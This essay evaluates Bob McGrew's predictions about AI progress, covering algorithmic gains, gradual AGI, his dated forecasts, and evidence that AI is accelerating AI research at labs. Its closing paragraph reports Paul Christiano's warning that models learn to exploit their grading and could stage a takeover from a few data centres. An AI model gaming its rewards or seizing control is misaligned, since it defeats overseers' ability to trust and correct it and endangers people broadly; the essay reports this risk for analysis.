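McGrew never defined "fundamental", and his claim could become impossible to refute if every later advance is counted as a refinement of something on his list. He treated tool use as an obvious improvement to reasoning, and an architecture that handles longer documents as an improvement to pre-training. But he counted reasoning as fundamental, even though it combines language models with reinforcement learning, both of which existed before 2020. So he can't require every part of an idea to be new. He seems to mean a way of turning compute into intelligence that existing methods didn't offer.

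The size of an improvement doesn't settle whether it is fundamental in this sense. In December 2024 McGrew considered algorithmic gains of two or three times impressive. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He said the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

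Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so those Claude models used less than five times as much. By McGrew's measure, a generation is a 100-fold increase in effective compute. For one of those Claude models to be a generation beyond GPT-4, better algorithms would have to account for at least a 20-fold increase. The comparison is rough because it involves two companies' models, but it suggests that he gave too much weight to data centres.

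It doesn't show that anyone found a fourth ingredient, because three successive threefold gains multiply to 27, which is more than enough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less compute to reach the same capability, and its examples include filtering the training data and a better way to encode the position of each word. A single large gain can be just as ordinary. In 2022 DeepMind showed that labs were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting the balance saved a lot of compute, and the result was still a transformer that predicted the next piece of text.

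OpenAI's recent progress in pre-training raises the same question. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) measures how well 13 of the company's models predict code they had not seen in training. It uses log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the right piece, and the model that Pachocki linked to the mathematical results scored about 0.76, or 47%. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

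If log-perplexity falls in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, as McGrew's relation suggests, then for log-perplexity to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm must grow seven times as fast. If effective compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would now have to grow about 78,000-fold a year. But it may have been growing much more slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reasoning and other later training. If effective compute for pre-training had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow about 17-fold a year. Larger runs and a backlog of ordinary improvements might provide that.

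The data don't show which of these possibilities is right. Plotting the same chart against training compute would help, and Raschka (2026) said in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that he would like to see this. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. He doubts this himself, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

A fairer test of McGrew's claim would be whether the best systems depend on a fundamentally new idea. Suppose that in 2035 they learn from each user by changing their own weights, with an algorithm like Sutton's, and are much worse at their jobs without it. The algorithm would count as a new fundamental idea, even if the network were still a transformer. A transformer with a very long context and good notes would fit McGrew's list. Frequent retraining on users' data would be harder to classify, but it should probably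 count in his favour because it uses methods that labs already have.

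## Whether AGI will arrive gradually, and when

McGrew gives no date for AGI in any of the three interviews. When he talked to Sequoia Capital about looking back from 2030 or 2035, he named no milestone for either year. He said the result by then might be AGI or something different.

McGrew expects AGI to arrive gradually. He means that AI's capability grows along an exponential curve, its effects spread slowly, and the people living through the change find it ordinary. Any of these could be true without the others. AI could improve explosively and still take decades to change most offices, or it could improve steadily and put one profession out of work within a year.

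### A curve with no memory

In December 2024 McGrew said that progress would feel continuous because an exponential curve has "no memory", in Wallstreetcn's translation. If a capability doubles every *d* months, its growth over any *t* months is

growth = 2^(*t*/*d*)

Exponential growth multiplies a capability by the same factor over any period of a given length, whenever that period starts. With a doubling time of four months, close to METR's figure for time horizons since 2023, the capability grows eightfold in the first year and eightfold again in the tenth. Someone comparing each year's models with the previous year's sees the same eightfold improvement every time, so no year stands out as the turning point.

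McGrew acknowledged to Sequoia that steady progress can still have sudden effects. OpenAI began training GPT-3 to write code in January 2020, but years passed before such models changed how programmers worked. He thought the models had improved steadily throughout and that their impact jumped once they crossed a threshold. Suppose an agent can handle one-hour tasks, but the typical assignment in some job takes eight hours. If the agent's limit doubles every four months, it won't be able to finish a typical assignment for a year, but a few months later it will be able to finish most of the job's assignments.

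McGrew also called the remaining problems "fractal". When AI takes over a piece of work, a closer look reveals smaller pieces that it still can't do, and the same thing happens when it takes over those. This is the main reason he doubts anyone will be able to point to the day AGI arrived.

### Why the effects spread slowly

McGrew told Y Combinator that people in 2018 would have described AGI as a model that could hold a conversation, pass the Turing test (in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person), look at things, write code and draw pictures. They expected it to automate every laptop job at once. By January 2025 models had had these abilities for years, but the jobs were still there. He called this a "deep mystery", according to VoiceTube's captions. He doubted that AI showed up in the productivity statistics, except through the building of data centres.

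He had offered a partial answer a month earlier, when he said that AI automates tasks, but most jobs include some tasks it can't do. In programming, AI automates routine coding first and working out exactly what to build last. He compared the 2018 forecasters to an engineer who expects a feature to take two weeks but needs two months because the work is more complicated than it looked.

An agent also needs to know a lot about the company it works in, including who is working on what and which ideas people have already tried. That knowledge is scattered across chat messages, documents and design files, and some of it exists only in people's habits. Somebody has to gather it before the agent can use it. Companies then have to change how they operate. McGrew told Sequoia that the models could already do much of the work in cybersecurity, and that organisations were the obstacle.

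Whatever people still have to do themselves becomes the bottleneck. McGrew expected AI to come up with scientific hypotheses and plan experiments before robots could carry them out. He imagined people looking back and asking why science was going only 30% faster when they had hoped for 300 times. A simple formula shows how that could happen. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, then

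speed-up = 1/(1 − *s*)

AI has to take over only 23% of a laboratory's work to make it go 30% faster. If AI takes over 90%, the work goes ten times faster, which is still far short of what McGrew's imagined questioners wanted. A 300-fold gain requires AI to take over 99.7%.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a similar position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat this delay as the start of the analysis, since regulators might find ways to make trials faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies,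 so a "normal" technology can still bring enormous change.

A small test at Epoch AI supports McGrew's distinction between tasks and jobs. The research group gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief*, concluded that AI could "not yet" automate the organisation. Eleven tasks at one organisation are limited evidence about the economy. But Epoch's work is mostly digital and its staff know AI well, so most employers will probably find automation harder.

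Spending on AI looks much less gradual. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would speed up even if neither company's did. Still, customers don't increase their spending this fast on something they have no use for. McGrew's case for gradual change is stronger for how work is reorganised than for how quickly customers buy AI.

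### His dated forecasts

McGrew did put dates on narrower predictions. Discussing computer use, which Anthropic had released in October 2024, he gave a rule of thumb for a technology that has a striking demo but is painful to use. After a year it is ten times better and people use it for limited purposes. After two it is surprisingly effective, but nobody can rely on it every time.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome by December 2026 |
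|---|---|---|
| Computer use in limited use after one year | December 2024 | Correct |
| Computer use surprisingly good but not dependable after two | December 2024 | Broadly correct, and the capability came early |
| Reasoning gains slow as easy improvements run out | June 2025 | No slowdown in overall progress |
| AI still orders of magnitude short of a real software engineer | December 2024 | Hard to score, but the gap has shrunk fast |
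| People still design and understand codebases for another year or two | June 2025 | Mostly holding |
| An AI-made film that people want to watch within two years | December 2024 | Due now, and partly a matter of taste |
| Robots in wide use at work within five years | December 2024 | Not due until the end of 2029 |

The usual test of computer use is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. Anthropic's first computer-use model completed 14.9% of them, or 22% when it could take more steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.4% in September 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 72.7% in February 2026, about the same as the people in OSWorld's original comparison. Use outside of tests also spread in this period. OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month, and by July it had added a successor to cheaper ChatGPT plans.

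"Ten times better" was too optimistic if it meant ten times fewer failures. Starting from the 22% result, the failure rate fell from 78% to 27% in 16 months, a factor of about three. The comparison is approximate because the later scores come from a corrected version of the test. An agent that matches people on OSWorld still falls short of 90% success, the first "nine" of reliability.

The forecast about reasoning is hard to check on its own because pre-training also improved quickly in 2026. Gains from reasoning may have slowed without users noticing, because better pre-training made up the difference. METR's evidence from Anthropic points to faster progress overall.

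McGrew didn't say what the "orders of magnitude" in software engineering measured. If he meant the length of task an agent can finish, METR's 50% time horizon is a relevant measure. It grew about 15-fold in the year between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, three orders of magnitude would take about two and a half years, which may be sooner than his phrase suggested.

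His expectation that people would keep designing and understanding codebases has held up better. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

### How ordinary it feels

McGrew joked that in the age of AGI people will ride to the office in self-driving cars, command an army of AIs, and find it a bit boring because the boss is still an idiot. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, thinks this kind of adjustment may already be happening. In *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), a podcast interview from August, he argued that society may have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it. He said most people had quietly adapted to abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years earlier.

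Whether Achiam is right depends mostly on the definition of AGI. AI has met the 2018 description that McGrew recalled. If the definition requires AI to do most of the intellectual work a person can, Epoch's test of its own jobs is a reason to think AI hasn't met it yet.

Getting used to AI is little evidence of how fast it is improving, though, because most people judge it by what it does for them this week and can adapt to fast progress as easily as slow. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the technology as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory.

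### AI that speeds up AI research

McGrew's steady curve might not hold if AI kept speeding up AI research. The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

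The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

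METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) argued that the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic has moved towards that view. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

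By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant "end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, and said that people remained involved even where AI had automated some components. Decrypt adds that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google credited the new model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. The October report is hard to reconcile with a later statement by Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, who called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

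Both assessments could be right. Anthropic may have handed more of its research to AI than Google has. AI can also write most of a lab's code without making the next model arrive sooner, if the researchers spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. METR has the advantage of being an outsider, while Google was assessing itself. Even so, METR's doubling is better evidence about Anthropic than about the whole field, where the comparable figure was 1.4.

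### When the doubling time shrinks

A faster pace doesn't by itself contradict McGrew. If the doubling time falls once from four months to two and stays there, the curve is steeper but still exponential, growing by the same proportion in equal periods. His picture fails if the doubling time keeps shrinking, as it would if the first doubling took four months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before.

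| Doubling time | Growth after 12 months | After 18 months | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 months | 8-fold | 23-fold | 32-fold |
| Falls once to 2 months | 64-fold | 512-fold | 1,024-fold |
| Starts at 4 months, then shrinks by 20% each time | about 17-fold | over 1,000-fold | no finite limit |

In the last row the doublings take 4, 3.2, 2.56 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 months. No real technology grows without limit, so something would have to slow the growth before then. But people living through it would have good reason to talk about a turning point, because the first year would bring little more than a good year's progress and the next six months would bring more than all the time before.

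Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the strongest case that the doubling time will keep shrinking. She starts by working out how much faster researchers must already be working. If better algorithms used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

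Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and the compute available for experiments. If compute stays fixed, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so she puts the current speed-up in labour at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. Better models would then speed up researchers further, helping them build better models sooner. If this compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings in much the same way, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

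In the same model, ideas get harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. The square root is also optimistic, because it lets extra labour make up for a shortage of experiments without limit. If 20% of research time went on waiting for experiments that AI couldn't shorten, research could never go more than five times faster, however quickly AI did everything else. This is McGrew's bottleneck argument applied to the AI labs, and it is probably the best defence of his steady curve. According to Lorica, however, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

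Kapoor and colleagues doubt the extrapolation for a different reason. Most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a widening gap between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If agents can't choose good research questions, people will have to keep choosing them, and their speed will limit the pace of research.

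Measuring Anthropic's pace again at the end of 2027 could help decide between these views. If it is still about twice the old pace, the speed-up was probably a single step that only made McGrew's curve steeper. A pace four times the old one would suggest that the doubling time is still shrinking.

### Slow offices and fast labs

McGrew's reasons for slow adoption don't rule out an acceleration in the labs, because they apply least to an AI company's own research. The work is already digital, and much of what an agent needs to know is in code and experiment logs. The staff can use new models before anyone else, and a failed experiment wastes computing time, whereas a failed medical treatment could kill a patient. If AI's capability doubled every two months while the share of firms using it for their core work rose by five percentage points a year, then after two years capability would have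 grown about 4,000-fold and the share by ten points.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, also takes little comfort from slow adoption. In November 2026, Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. His forecast gives no precise probability, and it depends on companies failing to control their systems as well as on rapid progress. But a takeover would require only a few very capable systems in a few data centres, so it could happen while most firms were still learning to use the previous year's models.
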